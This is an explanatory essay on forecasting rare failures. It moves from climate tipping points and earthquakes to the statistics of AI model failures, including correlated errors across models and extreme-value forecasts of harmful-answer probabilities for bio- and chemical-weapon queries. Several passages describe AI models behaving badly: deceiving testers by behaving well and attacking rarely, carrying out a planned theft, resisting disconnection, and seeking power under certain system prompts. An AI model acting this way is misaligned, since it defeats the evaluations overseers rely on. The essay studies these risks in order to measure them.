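A system can tip because conditions change too fast, which Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) call rate-induced tipping in *Tipping points in open systems*. Their simple model of the Earth's energy balance can also tip because of noise or because its stable state disappears, but they showed that a fast enough change is dangerous without either. Measuring how stable the current state is would not reveal this risk. An observer would need to know how fast conditions are changing and how fast a change the system can tolerate.

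### Abrupt warmings in the last ice age

A record of past events may show which kind of change occurred. During the last ice age, the climate around Greenland repeatedly jumped from cold to much milder conditions within decades, then eventually turned cold again. The ice there preserves a nearly year-by-year record of many of these jumps, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window before 17 of the warmings from the past 60,000 years. No warming followed a significant rise in both. They concluded that short-term fluctuations had pushed the climate from one state to another, and that early detection of such shifts might be "wishful thinking". The waiting times between warmings supported this conclusion because they fitted the exponential distribution that a memoryless process produces.

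Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011) disagreed in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*. They found weak warning signals when they analysed the events together, and thought a bifurcation under changing external conditions was the better explanation. Later analyses found signals in some frequency bands but not others. Such signals are hard to interpret partly because variance and autocorrelation are indirect measures. They can change because the noise changes, and a slowdown in one part of the climate may not show up in the one quantity that researchers measured.

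Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, avoided this problem by using volcanic eruptions as the disturbance. The ice core contains traces of 780 large eruptions, each of which briefly cooled the climate. Eruptions vary, but the average over many of them is close to a standard disturbance. He divided each cold and each mild period into thirds and used eight measurements from the ice to compare how the climate recovered from eruptions in each third.

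Responses to eruptions gave some warning of the abrupt coolings but apparently none of the abrupt warmings. Across the 526 usable eruptions in the cold periods, the average response was the same however close the next warming was. The mild periods had 220 usable eruptions. In the final third of these periods, just before the climate turned cold again, three of the eight measurements showed a larger response, which seemed to last about two years longer.

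Lohmann also repeated the older kind of test, and almost every measurement became more variable before the warmings as well. This does not necessarily contradict the direct test, because snowfall tended to increase during the cold periods, and thicker layers of snow preserve more of the year-to-year variation. The thicker layers alone could have raised the measured variance by up to about 13%, even if the climate's stability had not changed. Before the coolings the layers became thinner, which would have hidden part of any real increase. The direct test seems more trustworthy here, although it covers only eight measurements from one place and its positive result comes entirely from three of them.

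A forecaster in that ice age could still have estimated the chance of a warming from how often warmings had occurred. There were 22 cycles in about 48,000 years, or one every 2,200 years on average. If the waiting times are memoryless, the chance of a warming in any given century was about 4.5%, however long ago the last one was. With 22 events, the standard error of the estimated rate is about a fifth of its value.

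### Warning signs found after the fact

Researchers often look for warning signals in records of systems they already know collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this selection can produce false warning signals.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. Birth and death rates followed fixed rules, so nothing was pushing the populations towards collapse, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. When they examined the period before each collapse, as a historian of real collapses would, they found that these populations were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than others governed by the same rules.

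A population can collapse by chance only through a run of bad luck. In the data, that run looks like a series of large, correlated fluctuations, as critical slowing down does. Counting these fluctuations as successful warnings would be wrong, because a population partway through such a run is still more likely to recover than to collapse. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching bifurcation gave no false signals in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that this method is immune to them. Experiments with many replicates avoid the problem because the researcher also sees the populations that survive.

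The prosecutor's fallacy in their title comes from a Californian trial. An expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the attacker's description at less than one in 12 million, and the lower courts treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. In a city of millions, several people might match. For warning signals, the two probabilities are related by Bayes' theorem:

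P(collapse | signal) = P(signal | collapse) × P(collapse) / P(signal)

A warning signal that is useful for predicting common events can be almost useless for rare ones. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of collapses but also in 30% of systems that survive. A system that shows the signal has a 23% chance of collapsing if one system in ten collapses, but only a 0.27% chance if one in a thousand does.

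*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) applies this reasoning to honey bees. It separates four conditions: colonies can undergo this kind of sudden shift, the shift would produce slowing down, realistic measurements could detect the slowing, and the signal distinguishes colonies that later collapse from those that survive. Hive temperature did not give a warning that a beekeeper could act on.

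### Predicting earthquakes

Earthquakes are the hardest test of these ideas because researchers have searched for precursors for so long and know the rates of earthquakes so well. Friction holds two blocks of rock together while slow movement builds up stress, until the fault slips. This buildup over centuries seems similar to a flattening valley, so it is natural to expect a warning.

*Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson, Kagan and Mulargia, 1997) argues that large earthquakes may give no warning. Small earthquakes happen all the time, and any of them might grow into a large one. Whether one does depends on fine details of stress and friction throughout a large volume of rock, which nobody can measure. On this view, a large earthquake begins the same way as a small one, so there is nothing special to detect beforehand.

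Laboratory evidence suggests otherwise. When researchers squeeze rock samples until the rock slips, the slip starts slowly and accelerates over about a microsecond. Models suggest that this slow phase could last much longer on an uneven natural fault. Bletery and Nocquet claimed in 2023 that they had found it in satellite positioning data, and they defend that claim in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024).

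They used GPS stations within 500 km of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, and looked at the 48 hours before each. For every station they calculated how the ground would move if the fault had already begun to slip, then measured how far the actual movement pointed in that direction. The movements are far too small to see at a single station, so they added up the results from all 3,026 station records:

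S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²

Here u(t) is the measured movement at a station, g is the movement expected from early slip, and σ is the station's noise level. The terms should mostly cancel if the measurements are pure noise, but the sum rose during the last two hours or so. A rise at least as large relative to earlier fluctuations appeared in 0.3% of random stretches of data from the same stations.

Two other geologists, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, soon suggested that the two-hour signal came from errors that neighbouring GPS stations share. These errors can make a whole network seem to move together when the ground has not moved. According to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, Bradley and Hubbard subtracted this shared movement and found no two-hour signal, though their analysis was not peer reviewed.

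Bletery and Nocquet confirmed the result. They could make the correction for 31 of the earthquakes, using stations more than 200 km from the epicentre to estimate the shared movement. The signal disappeared after the correction, and a similar one appeared in the subtracted movement alone. They replied that distant stations would also move slightly if a fault slipped, so the correction could remove a real signal. They showed that this can happen by planting an artificial signal in real noise and applying the correction, which erased it. But they also reported that with other stretches of noise the correction usually made the planted signal clearer, which weakens their defence considerably.

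They then scrambled the expected movements among stations that had recorded the same earthquake. This should destroy a signal that comes from slip on the fault, but have less effect on one that comes from shared noise. Scrambled versions gave at least as strong a signal as the real one 6.5% of the time, or 8% when they left out the great Japanese earthquake of 2011. This test seems fairer than the one that gave 0.3%, because it keeps the noise of those particular two hours, and it shows only weak evidence. Three earthquakes also supply 39% of the weight in the sum, and the signal is much weaker without them.

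Some evidence still supports Bletery and Nocquet. The signal is strongest when they assume the correct fault locations and largely disappears when they assume faults 100 km away. When they expanded the dataset to 109 earthquakes, the final rise grew relative to the earlier fluctuations. They conclude that the signal's origin is unresolved, which seems right, though shared noise is the simpler explanation.

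Even if the signal is real, no one could yet use it to predict an earthquake, because it is visible only in the sum over dozens of them. Even an alarm that worked on single earthquakes could give mostly false alarms, because large earthquakes are so rare. Suppose a region has one large earthquake every 50 years, and a detector never misses one but gives a false alarm in one of every thousand two-hour periods. There are about 219,000 such periods in 50 years, so the region would have around 220 false alarms for every true one.

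Researchers continue to report other precursors. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) reports unusual patterns in background seismic noise in the days before five earthquakes, including those in Nepal in 2015 and in Turkey and Syria in 2023. *Seismic quiescence and activation prior to the 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (2025) reports both unusually low and unusually high seismic activity before that earthquake. In both cases the researchers already knew where and when to look. If a lull and a burst can each count as a warning, one or the other will often precede an earthquake by chance, unless the researcher fixes the region and the rule in advance.

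Some researchers had claimed that pulses in the Earth's magnetic field were a precursor to an earthquake in California. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* found no similar increase in pulses before another earthquake there in 2010, and most pulses recorded by one set of instruments did not match those recorded by another. The pulses were most frequent at the hours when people were most active, which suggests that people were causing them.

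### Forecasting earthquake rates

Seismologists have done much better with rates. In most regions, the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a year follows the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

The constant a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. A region that averages 20 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more would average two a year of magnitude 5 or more, one every five years of magnitude 6 or more, and one every 50 years of magnitude 7 or more. If the large ones occur independently, the chance of at least one of magnitude 7 or more in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, which an engineer can use to design a bridge.

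The small earthquakes are statistical precursors here, because there are enough of them to estimate the rate of large ones. Thirty years of records from this region would contain about 600 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, but probably one or none of magnitude 7 or more. Those 600 give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.04. When the forecast is extrapolated from magnitude 4 to magnitude 7, that error makes the rate of the largest earthquakes uncertain by about a third.

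One earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Seismologists model this with a constant background rate, to which each past earthquake adds an amount that fades with time. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013) fits such a model to small earthquakes around the site of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Japan in 2004, and finds periods before the large earthquake when the number of small ones differed from the number the model gives. But the site and date of the large earthquake were already known when these periods were identified.

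Foreshocks are hard to recognize before the larger earthquake happens. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in March 2011 came 51 hours after a smaller but still large one. A rate model would have raised the probability of another large earthquake during those hours, but it could not have identified the first earthquake as a foreshock, because most earthquakes of that size are not followed by a larger one.

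### Whether the largest events are different in kind

Extrapolating from small earthquakes to large ones assumes that they arise in the same way. Sornette (2009) argues in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* that in many systems, some of the largest events are "dragon-kings", outliers that have their own mechanism and do not belong to the same distribution as the rest. His six examples include the failure of materials under stress, epileptic seizures, falls in financial markets and earthquakes.

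If Sornette is right, rates extrapolated from small events would be too low for the largest ones, but the special mechanism behind the largest events might also give a special warning. Sornette associates dragon-kings with bifurcations and similar transitions, where feedback inside the system builds up before the event. *Prediction* (2010) describes and rejects the opposing view, that a great earthquake is only a small one that did not stop growing.

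An event's size alone is weak evidence that it is a dragon-king, an outlier produced by a special mechanism, because heavy-tailed distributions also produce isolated extreme events by chance. For example, under the Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1, the largest earthquake in a catalogue has a 22% chance of releasing at least ten times as much energy as the second largest.

Testing the claim of better predictability requires forecasts recorded in advance, including the ones that failed. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette writes that his group issued successful warnings before the peak of the American housing market in 2006 and before major falls in Chinese shares. These are his own examples, and they do not show how many warnings were followed by no fall. Markets also fall often enough that frequent warnings would sometimes be right.

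A related idea, that a stretch of fault can have its own regular cycle of earthquakes, did have a public test near Parkfield, California. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there since 1857, roughly one every 22 years. In 1985 the United States Geological Survey put the probability of another before 1993 at about 95%, and scientists surrounded the fault with instruments. The earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear short-term warning. The forecasters were right about the place and the size, but the six past earthquakes had made them far too confident about the timing.

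### What makes a rate forecastable

Earthquake rates can be forecast partly because the mechanism hardly changes. The Earth's plates load the same faults at nearly the same speed for thousands of years, so past counts are a fair guide to future ones. Abrupt warmings occurred once every 2,200 years on average during the ice age, but that rate did not hold afterwards. If it had, the chance of having none in the 11,700 years since the ice age ended would be about 0.5%, and there have been none. A forecaster who kept using that rate after the ice age would have been wrong from the start, and would have needed several thousand years without a warming to find out from the count alone.

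The record also has to be much longer than the average time between events. When events are independent, the relative standard error of a rate estimated by counting them is about one divided by the square root of their number, so it is about 10% with 100 events and 50% with four.

Few records are long enough to contain many of the worst events, so smaller events are important for forecasting them. A thousand small earthquakes help to forecast a large one because a known law relates their frequencies and there is some reason to think they share a cause. Without that connection, even a perfect count of small events would not help to forecast a large one.

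## Whether AI failures are random in the way physical events are

Chance affects an AI system only at certain points, and much of what makes it fail is settled before anyone uses it. Its failures can still look as random as earthquakes, because the same model may answer a question well one minute and badly the next.

### Where chance comes in

The most familiar source of chance in AI failures is the random draw of each token. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts many times with the same settings and found some failures in every configuration. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, altered the mix of failures but never eliminated them.

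Rounding in computer arithmetic adds a little more chance. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. A language model does many additions for every token, and their order can depend on how many other queries the chip is handling at the time. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first. Even greedy sampling can then pick a different token for the same prompt, and the rest of the answer may change too.

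Users and the environment probably matter more than rounding. They determine which requests arrive, what the earlier conversation contains, and what an agent finds when it opens a file or a web page.

A model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, do not change during use. Apart from rounding, they fix the probability of every possible next token for any given text, and the model's output is drawn at random from those probabilities. If the weights contain a flaw, such as a tendency to misread certain drug doses, every copy of the model has it from the first day. Training also involves chance, because developers start from random numbers and shuffle the data. Another run might not have produced the flaw, but each model is trained only once before its copies are deployed.

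### How inconsistent errors are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. They ran each model repeatedly on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

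Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability q and the right answer otherwise. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and measure error as squared distance from the right answer, which is one of the measures in the study. A wrong answer has an error of 2, so the average error is 2q. The average answer is (1 − q, q), and its error is 2q². The variance is the remainder, 2q − 2q², so

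error-incoherence = (2q − 2q²) / 2q = 1 − q

A model that fails on a question once in a million tries therefore has an incoherence of 0.999999. Rare random failures count as incoherent almost by definition, even if the model carries out the same well-planned theft every time it fails. A model that always fails on one rare input has an incoherence of 0 on that input.

The study covered three reasoning models that were at the frontier in summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the openly available Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers used ten different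 sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set, so the variance in those answers includes some effect of the prompt.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. On every task, the frontier models' errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was much more incoherent than the shorter half, but about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes the inconsistency, because a long argument may be able to support more of the available answers than a short one. Allowing more reasoning made errors slightly less incoherent in every model except Sonnet 4.

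When o4-mini answered each science question 320 times, averaging its answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged but left the bias unchanged. If variance made up half the error, averaging 32 answers would reduce it to 3% of the remaining error. Averaging is little help when an agent takes an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, because the agent cannot undo the action and average 32 attempts.

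Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, with a lot of noise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as the size of these models increased, so incoherence rose. But the models always chose the most likely token, and the variance came from different starting points instead of random sampling.

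Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, which would produce consistent errors.

### Objections to the accident theory

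*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, argues that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores as highly incoherent, even though it might be extremely capable and work against its users. The post also objects that small models miss the bottom of the bowl because they lack skill, which doesn't show what a very capable system would try to do. It adds that incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger.

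Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the study had measured only how consistent errors are across samples. He apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written hastily, and the team revised it. He defended the study itself, arguing that more capable systems made more incoherent errors in two of its three main comparisons and that the result for longer tasks was very robust. He thought a model whose wrong goals varied from copy to copy and over time would be safer than one with a single consistent wrong goal.

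The critics seem right about size. Sohl-Dickstein cites two comparisons, the bowl experiment and a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. A third comparison, the only one of the three that used real language models, gave a mixed result.

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently work towards the same unwanted outcome. But the bias would appear only if the system did this during testing. If it behaved well throughout, there would be no error to divide into bias and variance, and if it attacked at random once in a million tries, its error would be almost all variance.

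One commenter on RobertM's post defended the study more carefully, arguing that if AI systems became very good at achieving things before they learned the right goals, their failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that this is not happening. The commenter called the evidence "extremely weak", which seems fair for a study of 2025 models answering mostly exam-style questions.

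The larger problem for forecasting is that the study measures common errors. With 30 attempts per question, an error that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would be absent from 97% of the questions. Even if the accident theory is right, the rate of accidents is still unknown. Industrial accidents also often combine a chance event with an existing design fault.

### When copies share a flaw

Two copies of a model draw their tokens separately, so their sampling noise is independent, but they share the same weights. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year. The failures could be independent of each other. Alternatively, there could be a 0.1% chance that the weights contain a flaw that makes every copy fail on the same day, perhaps after an update to a program they all use, and otherwise no copy fails.

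| | Separate causes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10^-3000 | 0.1% |

If a country could cope with ten AI failures at once but not with a thousand, a flaw shared by many systems turns many tolerable risks into one catastrophic risk, although the average number of failures is the same as if the systems failed independently.

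A year without failures is weaker evidence of safety when all copies of a system share a flaw. If failures in different copies have separate causes, a year without failures across 1,000 copies puts an upper bound of 0.3% on each copy's yearly risk, by the rule of three. If every failure depends on the same flaw and the same trigger, the year counts as a single trial and rules out only yearly risks above 95%.

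Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared companies and designs.

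Random picking is too low a baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times each. Agreement between pairs of models averaged roughly 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Some of the agreement remains after this correction, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

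Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to tell which models fail independently. Pairs of models whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers differed least. They found a better guide by measuring how much more a compression program could shrink two models' texts together than separately, after correcting for how often each byte appeared. The shared-error score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs by this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

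Voting among models can correct fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently. If 15 models each answered 80% of questions correctly and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 1.6% of the questions, no model was right. If 15 models were each wrong half the time and erred independently, they would all be wrong on only 0.003% of questions.

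Programs written by AI fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as Knight and Leveson found for programs written by people. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average failure similarity of 2.04, on a scale where 0 means independence. Programs from the same model failed together more on difficult inputs, which suggests that redundancy may help least in the unusual cases where people most need it.

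Different models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation must come from the events themselves, since a surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research.

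Errors that models share can hide failures as well as multiply them. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A developer who uses an AI judge to count rare failures could miss those that the judge and the deployed system are both prone to.

All these studies are about frequent mistakes, and there have been too few catastrophic failures to measure how correlated they are. But identical copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw in one copy's weights is in all of them.

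### A process that changes

The mechanism behind earthquakes hardly changes, but developers often replace a model within months. Estimating a failure rate to within 10% requires 100 failures, so a model used for six months would have to fail about 200 times a year. Catastrophic failures would be far rarer than that, so most of the record would come from older models, which may not have the same flaws. An update can also introduce a new flaw into every copy on the same day.

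Unlike the random pushes in a physical system, users adapt. Suppose a failure needs eight conditions, each with ten possible settings. Random use would produce it once in 100 million tries. Someone who can tell when each condition is right needs at most 80 tries, because they can work on one condition at a time. Such a failure is not memoryless, because the more the person has tried, the closer they may be to succeeding. Their partial successes might serve as precursors if the developer can see them.

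No law like the Gutenberg–Richter law for earthquakes relates an AI system's small failures to its worst ones. A model that often gets dates wrong need not be more likely to help someone attack a power grid. The closest equivalent may be the small probabilities with which many different inputs elicit the same harmful behaviour.

### Failure as the crossing of a threshold

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using catastrophe theory to model AI catastrophes as bifurcations. A control parameter α, such as computing power, the strength of an attack or how independently a system acts, varies at random. Below a critical value α_c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss Y is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss depends on how far that state is from the safe one.

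The main theorem assumes that for large losses

P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. A very large loss is then almost as likely as a crossing of the threshold, so a developer could limit the risk of disaster by keeping α away from α_c. Perrier also derives a heavy-tailed distribution of losses.

The two results require opposite assumptions. To get the heavy tail, Perrier assumes that the loss grows as a power k of the distance past the threshold, (α − α_c)^k. A loss above y then requires α to pass the threshold by an amount proportional to y^(1/k), which grows with y instead of shrinking. The tail also depends on how α varies. If k is 1 and the distance past the threshold is exponentially distributed, the losses are too, and their tail is thin. The losses have a power-law tail only if α does.

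An ordinary α would produce a heavy-tailed loss if the loss were largest at the threshold and fell off beyond it as (α − α_c)^−k. A loss above y would then require α to land within a distance proportional to y^(−1/k) of the threshold, so its probability would shrink at the same rate. But this would make large losses much less likely than crossings, which contradicts the theorem. A system just past the threshold would also do more harm than one far past it, which is hard to believe.

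Perrier's working example is a landscape whose height at x is x³ − αx. It has a valley only when α is above zero, at x = √(α/3). So there is no safe state below the threshold of α = 0, and just above it the valley is close to x = 0, with no large jump.

The paper contains no data and leaves open what α represents. To use the model, a developer would have to identify α and x in a real system, find the threshold and measure how α varies. If AI failures did come from bifurcations, critical slowing down might give some warning. But a chatbot without memory starts each conversation from the same weights, so it has no lasting state whose recovery could slow from one conversation to the next. An agent that keeps notes for months, or a group of agents that respond to one another, could have such a state, but someone would have to find a way to measure it.

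## Forecasting failures from near-failures in a small test

AI systems have no general equivalent of the earthquake law, but some language model failures seem to follow a similar pattern. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it gets a harmful answer. Among requests that a model nearly always refuses, the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Jones and colleagues test 1,000 or fewer requests and use this pattern to forecast failures among tens of thousands, even when every answer in the test was harmless.

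### How the largest value in a sample grows

The method relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample grow with the size of the sample. The simplest case is a quantity X with an exponential tail:

P(X > x) = e^(−x)

In a sample of n independent values, the chance that all of them are below ln n + z is

(1 − e^(−z)/n)^n ≈ exp(−e^(−z))

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the distribution of the maximum shifts upwards by ln n as the sample grows but keeps the same shape. Multiplying the sample size by ten always adds about 2.3 to the typical maximum, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to ten million. Statisticians call exp(−e^(−z)) the Gumbel distribution.

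The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem covers a much wider range of distributions. It shows that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution. Tails that fall off roughly exponentially lead to the Gumbel distribution. Power-law tails, like those of the losses discussed earlier, lead to the Fréchet distribution, and many quantities with an upper limit lead to the reversed Weibull distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate values larger than any in the sample without knowing the full distribution, provided the sample reaches into the tail and the forecaster has picked the right type.

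### From test scores to a forecast

The developer starts with m test queries from the same distribution as the queries in deployment, and estimates the elicitation probability p of each. The next step is to turn each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a rising straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually give impossible values. The score has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, 0.37 for 0.5 and 2.25 for 0.9.

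The developer then keeps only the ten highest scores. The highest counts as a level that one query in m + 1 reaches, the next as a level that two in m + 1 reach, and so on. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the share S of queries that score above ψ should follow

log S = aψ + b

where a is negative. Ordinary least squares gives the line that best fits the ten points. To forecast the worst of n queries, the developer sets S to 1/n and solves for the score, then turns the score back into a probability:

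ψ = −(log n + b)/a

p = exp(−exp(−ψ))

Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1% at least 10^-4. Between these two thresholds, −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
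|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. The forecast is that the worst query out of 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training that the scores should have a Gumbel-type tail. As developers train a model with more computing power, its average loss on new text (the −log of the probability it gives to that text) falls along a straight line on logarithmic scales. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is a crude form of optimization, so it might follow the same pattern. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

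### Three kinds of risk from one line

The last column of the table is the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues' term for the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query. This risk matters most when an attacker can find that query and repeat it.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches a probability of one half at about 2.4 billion queries, so about one query in 2.4 billion would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

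Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when every query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

On the same line, the aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 74% for a million. It can be high even when each query looks fairly safe, because many small probabilities add up.

An error in the line can affect these forecasts very differently. A slope estimated from ten points could easily be off by 30%. If the score in the example really rose 30% faster with each tenfold increase in queries, one in 81 million queries would score above one half. If it rose 30% more slowly, one in 1.3 trillion would. Over the same range of slopes, the forecast score of the worst query among 100,000 would only vary from about 0.005 to 0.04.

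### Tests on harmful requests

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 different queries. The researchers discarded any query that already contained the key part of the answer.

Estimating 100,000 small probabilities by sampling answers would have required too much computation. For most experiments, the researchers instead chose one harmful sentence for each substance and calculated the exact probability that the model would write it, which takes a single run of the model. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. They then split the queries at random into small test sets and large deployment sets, and compared the forecast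 from each test set with the actual highest probability in deployment.

In the paper's main example, with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Over a wider range of sizes, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that percentage and that average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so many of these misses would make little practical difference. Measured as a plain difference in probability, the average error was below 0.02.

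The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normally distributed. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

The Gumbel method needs a test large enough to include queries from the tail. With 100 test queries and 10,000 in deployment, the two methods had similar errors of 2.2 and 2.1 orders of magnitude. The top ten queries out of 100 are not very extreme. With 1,000 test queries, the Gumbel method's error fell to 1.3, while the other method's stayed at 2.0.

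The difference was larger for behaviour frequency. The researchers measured the probability of one informative word in the harmful sentence, given the words before it. They made forecasts only when no test query exceeded the threshold, so simply counting failures would have given an estimate of zero. The Gumbel forecasts were wrong by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the log-normal ones by between 3.3 and 4. For aggregate risk over up to 500,000 queries, the Gumbel forecasts were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude and the log-normal ones by 2.5.

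The probability of one exact sentence is a rough stand-in for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the informative word. The forecast correctly warned of 75% of the cases in which the worst test query produced that word less than half the time but the worst deployment query produced it more than half the time. This figure does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

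Angell and colleagues, who have a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with less compute, also used extreme value theory to forecast average and worst-case harm on queries outside their test set, and they report that the forecasts were accurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates for individual queries would improve the forecasts further. However, those estimates would reduce only the error in the scores, and chance would still determine which queries entered the test.

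### Tests on misaligned actions

The same method can forecast how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role, such as health adviser or sales assistant. Some of these prompts might make the model more inclined to seek power or resist control.

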